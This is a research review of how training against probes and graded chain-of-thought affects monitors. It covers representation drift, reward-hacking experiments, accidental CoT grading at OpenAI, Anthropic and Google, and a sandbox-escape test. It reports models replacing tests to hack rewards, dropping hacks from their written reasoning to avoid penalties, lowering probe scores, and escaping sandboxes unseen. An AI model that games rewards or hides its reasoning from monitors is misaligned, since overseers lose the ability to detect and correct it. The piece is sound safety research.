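In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no alignment training. The model replied to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They fitted each probe on 500 labelled replies, using layer 20 activations averaged over each reply.

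They then used the probes in two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict a set of toxic comments, and the loss included the probe's toxicity score. The gradient passed through the probe, so training could lower the score by changing the activations. The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better. For each of 10,000 prompts, the original model wrote five replies. The reply with the lowest probe score was marked as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. The probe was not used in training after that.

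Wehner and Fritz tried three safeguards. They trained on ten probes instead of one, kept some probes out of training, and fitted new probes afterwards. The last three columns of the table give AUCs after training.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chose the pairs | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
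| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic. With fine-tuning, the probe used in the loss scored about 0.03 lower than in the comparison run, and a retrained probe recovered that difference. Using ten probes brought no clear benefit. With DPO, ten probes looked better than one, but more surprisingly, held-out probes lost the most accuracy in the run that used no probe (top row).

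Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads, because the model has to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. This is hard to accept as it stands, because in both versions of DPO the model receives only pairs of texts, never a probe score. Any real difference between the two versions would have to come from which texts the probe and the classifier picked.

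The gap between 11% and 15% may also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap is only four replies. The retrained probes in the top row did worse than the held-out ones, even though they were fitted to the new activations. This may be because the less toxic model produced fewer toxic examples to train them on. If the new probes also had 500 replies to learn from, about 55 would have been toxic, compared with about 115 before training.

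The study shows that a probe can still work after a model has been trained on it. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that the study can't show what happened inside the model. The DPO model may have lost its toxic reasoning, or kept that reasoning and written more polite replies.

### A probe that reads a frozen copy

In the DPO runs, the probe scored replies using the original model's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did the same throughout reinforcement learning in *Features as Rewards*, where they trained Gemma-3-12B to hallucinate less, that is, to make fewer false factual claims. Using a large model with web search to check claims for the reward would have cost about $344,000 for 300 training steps by their estimate, while their probes cost about $3,800.

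The system has four probes. One finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the model receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

The trained model writes a correction, a frozen copy of the original model processes the text, and the two reward probes read the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's own activations can therefore affect the score only through the text it writes.

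With the complete system, Gemma hallucinated 58% less. That figure has three parts:

- **10 points** came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- **35 points** came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- **13 points** came from the retractions and corrections dealing with the false claims themselves.

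Switching the probes off would leave only the 10 points. The complete system also generated 32 candidate corrections each time and used the reward probes to help choose among them. With the same detection probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the headline figure required no training.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes would still work on the trained model. They chose the best of the 32 candidates using activations from the frozen copy, then again using activations from the trained model. The system corrected and retracted almost the same shares of false claims either way. The probes apparently ranked the candidates similarly from both sets of activations, though the test used only one seed (one training run) and did not cover thresholds.

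The evidence on the detection probes, which were not part of the reward, is less direct. The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. On the trained model's answers, 85–88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56–61% of the false claims. AUC is a different measure from these percentages, and the later test also relied on another probe to find where each claim began and ended, so we can't tell from these results how much the training reduced the probe's accuracy.

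The 58% figure also has a weakness, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the claims used to train the probes and graded the final answers. If Gemini labels a false claim as true, the probes can learn the mistake, the reward can teach it to the model, and the final grade will not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to guard against this. They also ruled out the possibility that the model improved the figure by making fewer claims, since the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6).

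They conclude that, in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, and that more training could change this.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments where it learned to hack the reward without being prompted to. In the coding environment, it could replace the tests for its program. In the medical chat, it received partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the third environment, it wrote short biographies for a reward that gave too much weight to detail. They repeated every experiment with ten seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

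Most of Wong and colleagues' analysis concerns coding. They used a probe fitted on separate deception data and a text monitor they call a judge. A flagged response lost 3 points of reward, as much as a correct solution earned. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

For comparison, they simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training, and the model learned to program at least as well with them.

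The rewards help explain this. Code that ran earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned another 3, so a successful hack earned 3.5. With a 90% accurate monitor, the average penalty for a hack was 2.7, leaving 0.8. An honest attempt passed the tests about 35% of the time, so it earned 1.55 on average, or 1.25 after penalties for false alarms, which was still more than a hack earned.

A real monitor might also catch 90% of hacks but always miss the same 10%. The average reward for a hack is still 0.8, but the hacks it misses always get 3.5 and the rest get 0.5. As in the earlier example of 1,000 runs, training then favours the hacks that the monitor misses, and the monitor's accuracy collapses. If the errors are random, every type of hack gets the same average reward, so training doesn't favour one type over another.

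By the same arithmetic, a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy would make a hack worth 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65, so hacking should score higher. The monitor needs an accuracy of about 82.5% before honest work scores higher. The 70% monitor did as well as the real ones partly because the real ones did so badly.

Nobody can use the simulated monitors in practice, because they require the true labels. They are still useful because they separate how often a monitor is wrong from whether its errors follow a pattern, and the pattern can matter more for training.

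The same pattern can affect other monitors. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues gave the responses to three other judges not used in training, whose accuracy fell by 30–34%. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 12–48% for the smallest drop. Still, the errors of the judges kept out of training were not independent of the training judge's errors.

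### Representation drift

A probe can miss more hacks after training because the model writes different text or because its activations for the same text have changed. Wong and colleagues separated the two by running each response through both the trained model and a frozen copy from before training. The representation drift is the probe's score on the trained model minus its score on the frozen copy. The text is the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the activations. For example, a response that scores 0.8 on the copy and 0.5 on the trained model has a drift of −0.3.

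With the deception probe, the drift averaged −0.24. No gradient had passed through the probe, which only triggered a deduction from the reward. An ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause the drift here, although earlier work had suggested it would not be.

The earlier mathematics allows for this. A reward puts no direct pressure on the activations, but the same weights produce both the activations and the text, and in these runs the probe read activations from the model being trained.

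The position of the drift suggests that the penalty caused it. The drift was large at layer 22, which the probe read, smaller at layer 18, and absent at layer 9, with a slight change in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. Reinforcement learning changes activations even without a penalty, but there is no obvious reason it would change them most at the layer the probe read. The model first learned hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning, and its activations drifted only once hacking was common.

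Wong and colleagues then built a more specific probe from responses in three runs trained without a monitor. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, no hacking broke out and the drift was 0.0 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.01). On seven new seeds, which used the same problems but mainly in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27), about as large as with the deception probe. To avoid the drift, developers would have to let a run go wrong, build a probe from it, and repeat the run with the problems in the same order, which is too expensive for most large models.

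The new seeds also show that a probe can deteriorate while the model behaves well. One further run suggests how. Its probe had a low alarm threshold and at first flagged about 60% of responses. The model never hacked, so every alarm was false, and each one reduced the model's reward. By the end, the probe raised almost no alarms, and the drift had reached about −0.2. The developers of such a model would have seen no hacking and fewer and fewer alarms. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored examples of hacking, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training.

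A gentler method is screening, which drops flagged responses from training without penalising them. It caused no drift, which makes sense because the model learns by comparing responses to the same problem. Screening leaves the probe's score out of that comparison, so the remaining responses get no extra reward for a lower score.

Screening did more to keep the probe working than to stop the model from hacking. The model still learned hacks that the probe missed. Even when the researchers screened with the true labels, it learned to hack in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack excluded responses in which the model replaced the tests but also solved the problem, or replaced them and still failed. Those responses stayed in the training data, so the model kept replacing tests.

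Penalties that made up a larger share of the reward suppressed hacking more (a correlation of −0.65 with the share of runs that failed), but they also tended to cause more drift. The correlation with drift was much weaker (−0.24), so penalty strength explains little of why some runs drifted and others didn't.

In the medical chat, screening combined with easier problems and a lower threshold reduced hacking to the level of runs with no loophole, whereas the original penalty had achieved nothing. But at that threshold the probe flagged 48% of honest responses in the validation data along with 75% of hacks. The result shows that discarding a lot of training data can help, but it is weak evidence for the probe's usefulness. In the biography environment, the probe caught 68% of stored hacks but only about 30% of those that emerged in training, and the improved version reduced hacking only slightly.

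### Reward shaping and direct penalties

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared a score that affects only the reward with one that sends a gradient into the model. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps, with three seeds, on programming problems with tests it could cheat. Their main detector, RET, is a small network that summarises the activations up to the current token and outputs a hacking score. They also used a variant of RET, a linear probe, and a simpler detector based on the average difference between hacking and honest text. Another language model wrote the examples for fitting the detectors, so none had to come from a model that really hacked.

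Reward shaping reduced the reward for flagged tokens. If a response had many strongly flagged tokens, it also lost its reward for passing the tests. This method did not pass gradients through the detector. The direct penalty included the detector's score in the loss and backpropagated through the detector.

Reward shaping with either RET or the linear probe kept hacking near zero in all three runs. The simplest detector also flagged ordinary text, and its run collapsed by step 90. Direct penalties were less reliable. The RET variant kept hacking low in two of three runs, and the other detectors eventually failed in all three.

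To test the detectors after training, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran 553 stored responses, 278 of them hacks, through the trained models. After reward shaping, RET and the linear probe still flagged nearly all the hacks. After training with direct penalties, none of the four detectors flagged any response in any of the three runs. In two of those runs the model had largely stopped hacking, but the detectors' output alone could not distinguish them from the failures.

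But RET could still distinguish hacking tokens from other tokens after the direct penalties, with an AUC of 0.992–0.993. Scores for hacking tokens had dropped below the alarm threshold but generally remained higher than those for other tokens, so a lower threshold might repair the detector. Setting one would require running labelled examples through the trained model, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu have not tested whether the repair would last if training continued. Their test also used stored text, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would catch new kinds of hacks.

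The two methods differed in their rewards as well as in the gradient. Reward shaping removed the reward for passing the tests when the detector caught a hack, whereas the direct penalty left that reward in place, so the model gained most by continuing to hack and lowering the detector's score. Fel and colleagues come closer to isolating the gradient's effect, because they compared runs that used the same kind of score with and without the gradient. In their reward-hacking experiments, letting the gradient through substantially damaged the original probe even when hacking stopped, but a retrained linear probe recovered the lost performance.

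### When a probe scores below chance

Retrained probes did well in most of these studies, but the examples used for retraining can mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The reward depended only on the model's answers, so nothing trained the model against a probe.

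Jayabahu fitted a probe to read the secret bit from conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, its AUC was 0.006. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of conversation, had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low AUC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

An AUC near zero is very different from one near 0.5. A probe with no information about the bit would score about 0.5, whereas this one got nearly every comparison backwards. With allies, the secret bit and the required answer are always the same, so the examples can't determine which of them the probe learns to read. With rivals they are opposites. A probe that reads the required answer will then rank the cases in exactly the wrong order, and

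AUC for the bit = 1 − AUC for the required answer.

The same ambiguity can make retraining a probe look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each wording, using only conversations with allies, had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. A fixed probe, fitted only once, ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

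A refitted probe is sometimes a better choice than the unchanged one. In a harder version of the game, where the model had to work out the bit from other facts, a probe carried over from the original game fell to 0.282, while a refitted one reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

In the experiment's main game, the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. That probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which developers who have never caught their model lying won't have.

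Information can remain in a model even when a retrained probe fails to detect it. Fel and colleagues used a standard method to remove linear information about the background at one layer of an image network. The original probe's AUC fell to 0.44 and a retrained linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The information was still there in a form that linear probes couldn't detect, and two layers later linear probes worked again. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels of monitoring: the original probe, a retrained probe of the same type, a more flexible probe, a probe on another layer, and a separate model. Each level allows more of the original monitor to change, so success at a later level shows less about whether the original still works.

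### Why the results differ

| Experiment | How training used the score | The original probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | To choose pairs, read from the original model | AUC 0.977–0.987 |
| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | In the loss, with a gradient | AUC 0.942–0.958 |
| Prasad and colleagues | As a reward, read from a frozen copy | Similar choice of corrections |
| Wong and colleagues, penalty | As a deduction from the reward | Drift of −0.24 |
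| Wong and colleagues, screening | To drop flagged responses | No drift |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, shaping | As a deduction from the reward | Nearly all stored hacks flagged |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, direct penalty | In the loss, with a gradient | No alarms |

The gradient explains only part of this. Wehner and Fritz let the gradient pass through their probe, and its performance dropped only slightly. Wong and colleagues blocked the gradient and still found drift.

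The fine-tuning result probably reflects weak training pressure. The penalty barely changed the behaviour, reducing toxic replies only from 38% to 35%, so there is no reason to expect it to have changed the probe much more. By contrast, Ustaomeroglu and Qu made their direct penalties about as strong as the main training signal and applied them for 720 steps.

A deduction from the reward damaged the probe in one coding environment but not in the other, perhaps partly because hacking still scored higher than honest attempts in the first. On stored responses, the deception probe in Wong and colleagues' study caught 51% of hacks and flagged about 10% of honest responses. By the earlier arithmetic, a hack scored about 2.0 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.3, so the model had an incentive to hack from the start, and the drift followed once it did. RET caught every hack in its initial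 test, with 14 false alarms among 275 honest responses, so the model had little to gain from hacking and few false alarms to train away.

The two studies also differ in how strongly they penalised the trained model for moving away from its original version. The penalty coefficient was 0.02 in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's runs and 0.001 in Wong and colleagues'. The training programs may scale this penalty differently, but a stronger penalty would tend to preserve the activations a probe relies on. Neither explanation covers the specific probe on new seeds, which drifted even though it was accurate and suppressed hacking.

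The case for a frozen copy is stronger because it has been compared with an alternative, though only in one setting. Fel and colleagues trained language models to be less harmful, using either a fixed direction read from a frozen copy or probes that they kept updating as the model changed. At the same level of usefulness, the models trained with the frozen copy were less harmful, and harmfulness was easier to detect in them afterwards.

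## What happened when laboratories graded written reasoning

In Wong and colleagues' runs, a penalty in the reward made a probe less reliable even though the reward never scored the activations directly. A chain of thought is more exposed, because rewards act directly on what the model writes. If the score depends on the reasoning in any way, the text that monitors use as evidence becomes part of the training loop, and training can change it.

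Suppose a programming task gives 10 points for a successful hack and an average of 6 for honest work, and a grader deducts 8 points if the reasoning mentions the hack. A successful hack then scores 2 points if the reasoning mentions it and 10 if it doesn't. If the model can't hack without writing out a plan, honest work scores highest and the penalty succeeds. If it can, the penalty trains it to leave the plan out. In both cases the reasoning no longer mentions hacks and, as with a silent probe, the developers can't tell which happened.

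In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that a language model could catch another model cheating on programming tasks much more reliably by reading its reasoning than by reading only its actions. When they penalised the cheating model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI has since had a policy against directly grading the reasoning of models in training, according to its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*.

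A company can accidentally break such a policy if the grader, a language model that scores each attempt, receives the reasoning along with the answer.

### OpenAI's accidents

OpenAI found in 2026 that some of its training runs had graded the models' written reasoning. A new automated system found the problem in runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. All the affected models had already been released. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, a repost of the announcement, adds that OpenAI has fixed the parts of the reward that caused the problem.

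OpenAI reported "no clear reductions in CoT monitorability", though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It wasn't clear to Redwood whether that was 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of one portion.

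OpenAI bases its conclusion on three comparisons. First, the grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as well as the scores from two versions without access that were given slightly different prompts. Second, a monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. Third, OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

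In the third comparison, researchers deliberately graded reasoning to see how much training it takes to change it. The amounts of training they tried didn't substantially change the properties they examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than were graded during the training of any of the released models.

### The monitorability score

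Monitorability is the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind the score, turns this into a number:

score = (share of bad cases the monitor flags) × (share of good cases it passes).

A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and passes 95% of good ones scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores zero, because it passes nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

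There are three kinds of test. The first changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. The second checks whether the monitor can tell how the model solved a problem, and the third checks whether it can tell if the output has some property, such as being a hack. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a way to stop noisy cases from distorting the tests that change the prompt.

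The score depends on the model, the monitor and the set of tests. The main results in *Monitoring Monitorability* use GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and a better or worse monitor would give the same reasoning a different score.

### Could the tests have found a small effect?

Suppose grading makes a model completely hide one kind of misbehaviour, which accounts for 1% of the bad cases in the tests. The monitor's catch rate falls from 90% to 89.1%, and the score from 0.855 to 0.846. With 1,000 bad cases before training and another 1,000 after it, chance alone typically changes the measured catch rate by about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the real loss. The developers would need about 18,000 bad cases each time to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. A flat score is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it does almost nothing to rule out one this small.

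Redwood worried more about thoughts that the tests don't cover. In its hypothetical scenario, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a misaligned wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down in exactly those cases. The model learns to stop mentioning the wish but otherwise reasons as before, so the monitorability score doesn't change. The comparison of graders wouldn't reveal the problem either. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different prompts could plausibly disagree 3% of the time. If they do, the comparison can't rule out a 1% disagreement caused by the reasoning, let alone 0.1%.

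Reading samples of the reasoning would help only if there were enough of them. If a model mentions such a wish in one run out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no mention even when nothing has suppressed it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one mention requires about 3,000 runs, and the developers would need that many from both before and after the grading.

Whether such rare cases could change a model depends on the amount of training. In Redwood's scenario, they make up 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review gives ten times that figure, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Redwood argues that the full training run may have been so large that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI keeps the size secret for commercial reasons. If it was ten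 trillion tokens, which Redwood suggests only as a possibility, 15 in a million would be 150 million tokens, so the correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

The best evidence on how grading affects written reasoning comes from experiments in which OpenAI deliberately graded it. Redwood found the experiments compelling for the properties they measured. But grading may change some properties much faster than others. For example, a model may stop mentioning a rare wish long before or long after it starts to sound more confident. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the ones that matter.

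Even with these doubts, Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about using the affected models. It saw perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had taught them to hide misaligned goals or similar thoughts. A model that had learned this might still write down its plans when it tried to do damage, so a monitor could stop it. The bigger problem would be that developers never found out the model had such goals.

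How convincing the evidence is also depends on trust in OpenAI, because Redwood did its own reasoning but relied on OpenAI's data. Redwood found the post very reasonable if it gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on everything left unexplained, but "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to reassure readers. For example, OpenAI's staff told Redwood that the scenario about power was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

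### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic had already reported similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three:

- **Claude Opus 4:** the part of training that scores the model had access to its reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't settled whether it wanted to avoid this.
- **Claude Opus 4.6:** a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.
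- **Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6:** a separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes and went unnoticed for a long time.

Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the earlier error in Opus 4.6. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process to catch most such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 examples does is about 1 in 4,000. But the same inspection would catch an error that affects 0.01% of samples only about 1% of the time.

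Redwood also suggests a test that works at a larger scale. A program changes only the reasoning in a record and checks whether the reward changes. This applies the method of the attention-swapping experiment to a reward, and also tests for an effect directly.

Redwood also praised Anthropic for reporting the errors openly, and noted that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting that readability hadn't been a top priority. In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly" keeping its models' reasoning out of training, and pointed to how freely OpenAI's o3 wrote about its intention to misbehave. OpenAI's own accidents, which came to light later, didn't involve o3, but they show how little outsiders can infer about a company's training from one model's candid reasoning.

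The Anthropic errors also show why such accidents make poor experiments. A reader's comment on Redwood's post quotes a description in which the exposure was limited to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. If the model's reasoning were less open on office tasks than on programming, the cause could be the grading or the nature of office work. The programming tasks wouldn't be a clean comparison group either, because the same weights handle every task, and a habit learned on one kind of task can spread to others.

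### A comparison run at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives clearer evidence from a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage about this run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

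Suppose the 26% is a rise in the number of hacks, and that there were 1,000 hacks at first, of which 888 appeared in the reasoning and 112 didn't. By the end there would be 1,260, of which about 801 would appear in the reasoning and 459 wouldn't. Someone monitoring the model by counting only the hacks it wrote about would report a 10% improvement, or a much bigger one if they counted words instead. The number of words fell further, perhaps because the model described its hacks more briefly or stopped writing about hacks that it considered and rejected.

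Google could see the difference because it had measures based on the solutions, independent of the model's written reasoning. It also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, so ordinary training probably doesn't explain the 61% fall. The rise in hacking is weaker evidence of harm from the penalty, since a model often hacks more as training goes on simply because hacking earns reward.

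This compares only two runs, and a small run may not predict a large one. But the result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so leaving them out of the reasoning directly raised the reward. OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning but seem to have mostly ignored it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the small run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

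We know about all these cases because the companies looked for the problem and published what they found. A company that reports no accidents may not have had any, or may not have checked. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much better they do with access to the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

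### Losses that grading doesn't explain

Reasoning can also become less useful to monitors even when nobody grades it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studied two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning. The other is controllability, the ability to follow instructions about the reasoning, such as to leave something out or use another language.

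Models that were better at predicting text after initial training could solve more without written reasoning, and some changes in network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

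Earlier results on controllability had been more reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that they followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models followed them more often, while models with more training after the initial stage followed them less often. The training result seems to conflict with the November finding about reinforcement learning, unless the effect depends on the kind of training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher controllability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

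It is also an open question whether more controllable models are harder to monitor, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026). The paper cites a study in which controllability predicted which models would disguise their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. The prediction held for some instructions, such as starting sentences in a set way, but not for others, such as changing the case of letters.

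AISI reached a similar overall conclusion from its tests of models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published in December, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

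Accidental grading probably didn't cause the jump from 6 to 40 minutes. Redwood distinguishes a model's propensity to write down its thoughts from its need to do so, and thinks that training against the reasoning mostly affects the propensity. When a model solves a hard problem without written working, that shows the need has fallen. Accidental grading could still do more damage to a more capable model, because in the example with the 8-point penalty, grading taught the model to hide its hacks only if it could hack without a written plan.

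Damaged reasoning cannot explain the results of another AISI test, because the monitor read only the model's actions. The model had to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

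Some other causes are much harder to separate from grading, because they also change what a model tends to write. One is spillover, in which training that scores only the answer changes the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues warned that this can happen. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* studied it by training the small model Qwen3-4B on puzzles while penalising certain features of its output, such as a particular word, and never its reasoning. Spillover may happen because an answer builds on the reasoning before it. If harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, rewarding the answers also makes such reasoning more common. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that spillover contributed more than the accidents did.

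Models can also learn guarded reasoning from other models. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, so a new model could pick up the habit even if no grader ever had access to its own reasoning. Developers can instead train for informative reasoning, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* does without a monitor. But inheritance makes it harder to find a clean comparison for any of these accidents. A later model trained without the faulty grader may have learned from one trained with it, and if both reason in the same guarded way, comparing them will show no effect of grading.

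## How to validate an explanation that is already in use

Developers who have trained a model on a probe's output, or on grades of its reasoning, can no longer use that probe or reasoning as an independent check on the model. Some people argue that developers should never train models this way. Others think such training could make models safer, as long as another method remains to check the result.

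### The dispute over training on internals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train a model only on its output, never on a technique for analysing how it reached that output, because they need the technique to detect when the model misbehaves.

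Mowshowitz extends the rule to indirect influence, such as repairing the training tasks in which a monitor has caught a model cheating. He advises developers to treat this kind of pressure as precious and use it wisely, which is closer to limiting it than banning it. Taken literally, the rule would stop them from acting on anything their monitors find.

Yudkowsky's wording also allows for disagreement. Just before that sentence, he writes that training against a detector works partly towards more aligned thoughts and partly towards unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The balance depends on the case, and it varied widely across the probe experiments. Both effects appeared in OpenAI's experiment with a cheating model, which Mowshowitz discusses. Early in training, the penalty produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than an ordinary one. Later, the agent learned to fool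 the monitor.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the largest probe experiment, defends research on training that uses model internals, though he isn't sure that companies should train their most advanced models this way. He argues that all training rewards some stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow stand-ins based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. Internals may make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Training also tends to find the easiest change that raises the score, so fooling a probe only has to be harder than learning the intended behaviour.

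A reader of the essay replied that it matters most to have a detector that was kept out of training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning text, and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have nothing deeper to check. The reader also expects companies to use any method that seems to work until someone shows that it hides problems, and thinks this is the wrong way round.

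Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, so if linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work. This answer is persuasive only if somebody has kept those other methods out of training and can show that they still work. Nanda also thinks it is unsettled whether interpretability is useful for auditing, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

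Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe at intervals, say every 100 steps, though he thinks it would probably make the training more effective. A model trained against one fixed probe can avoid detection by moving information to another direction, where a new probe can probably find it. If the probe is regularly retrained, the model can only avoid detection for good by storing the information in a form that no such probe can read. One reader objected that if a model has only moved the information so far, the next retraining should be no riskier than the last. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on the model's readability itself.

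Fel and colleagues' comparison is consistent with his worry, since harmfulness was easier to detect in models trained with a fixed direction than in models trained against updated probes. But they also read the fixed direction from a frozen copy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

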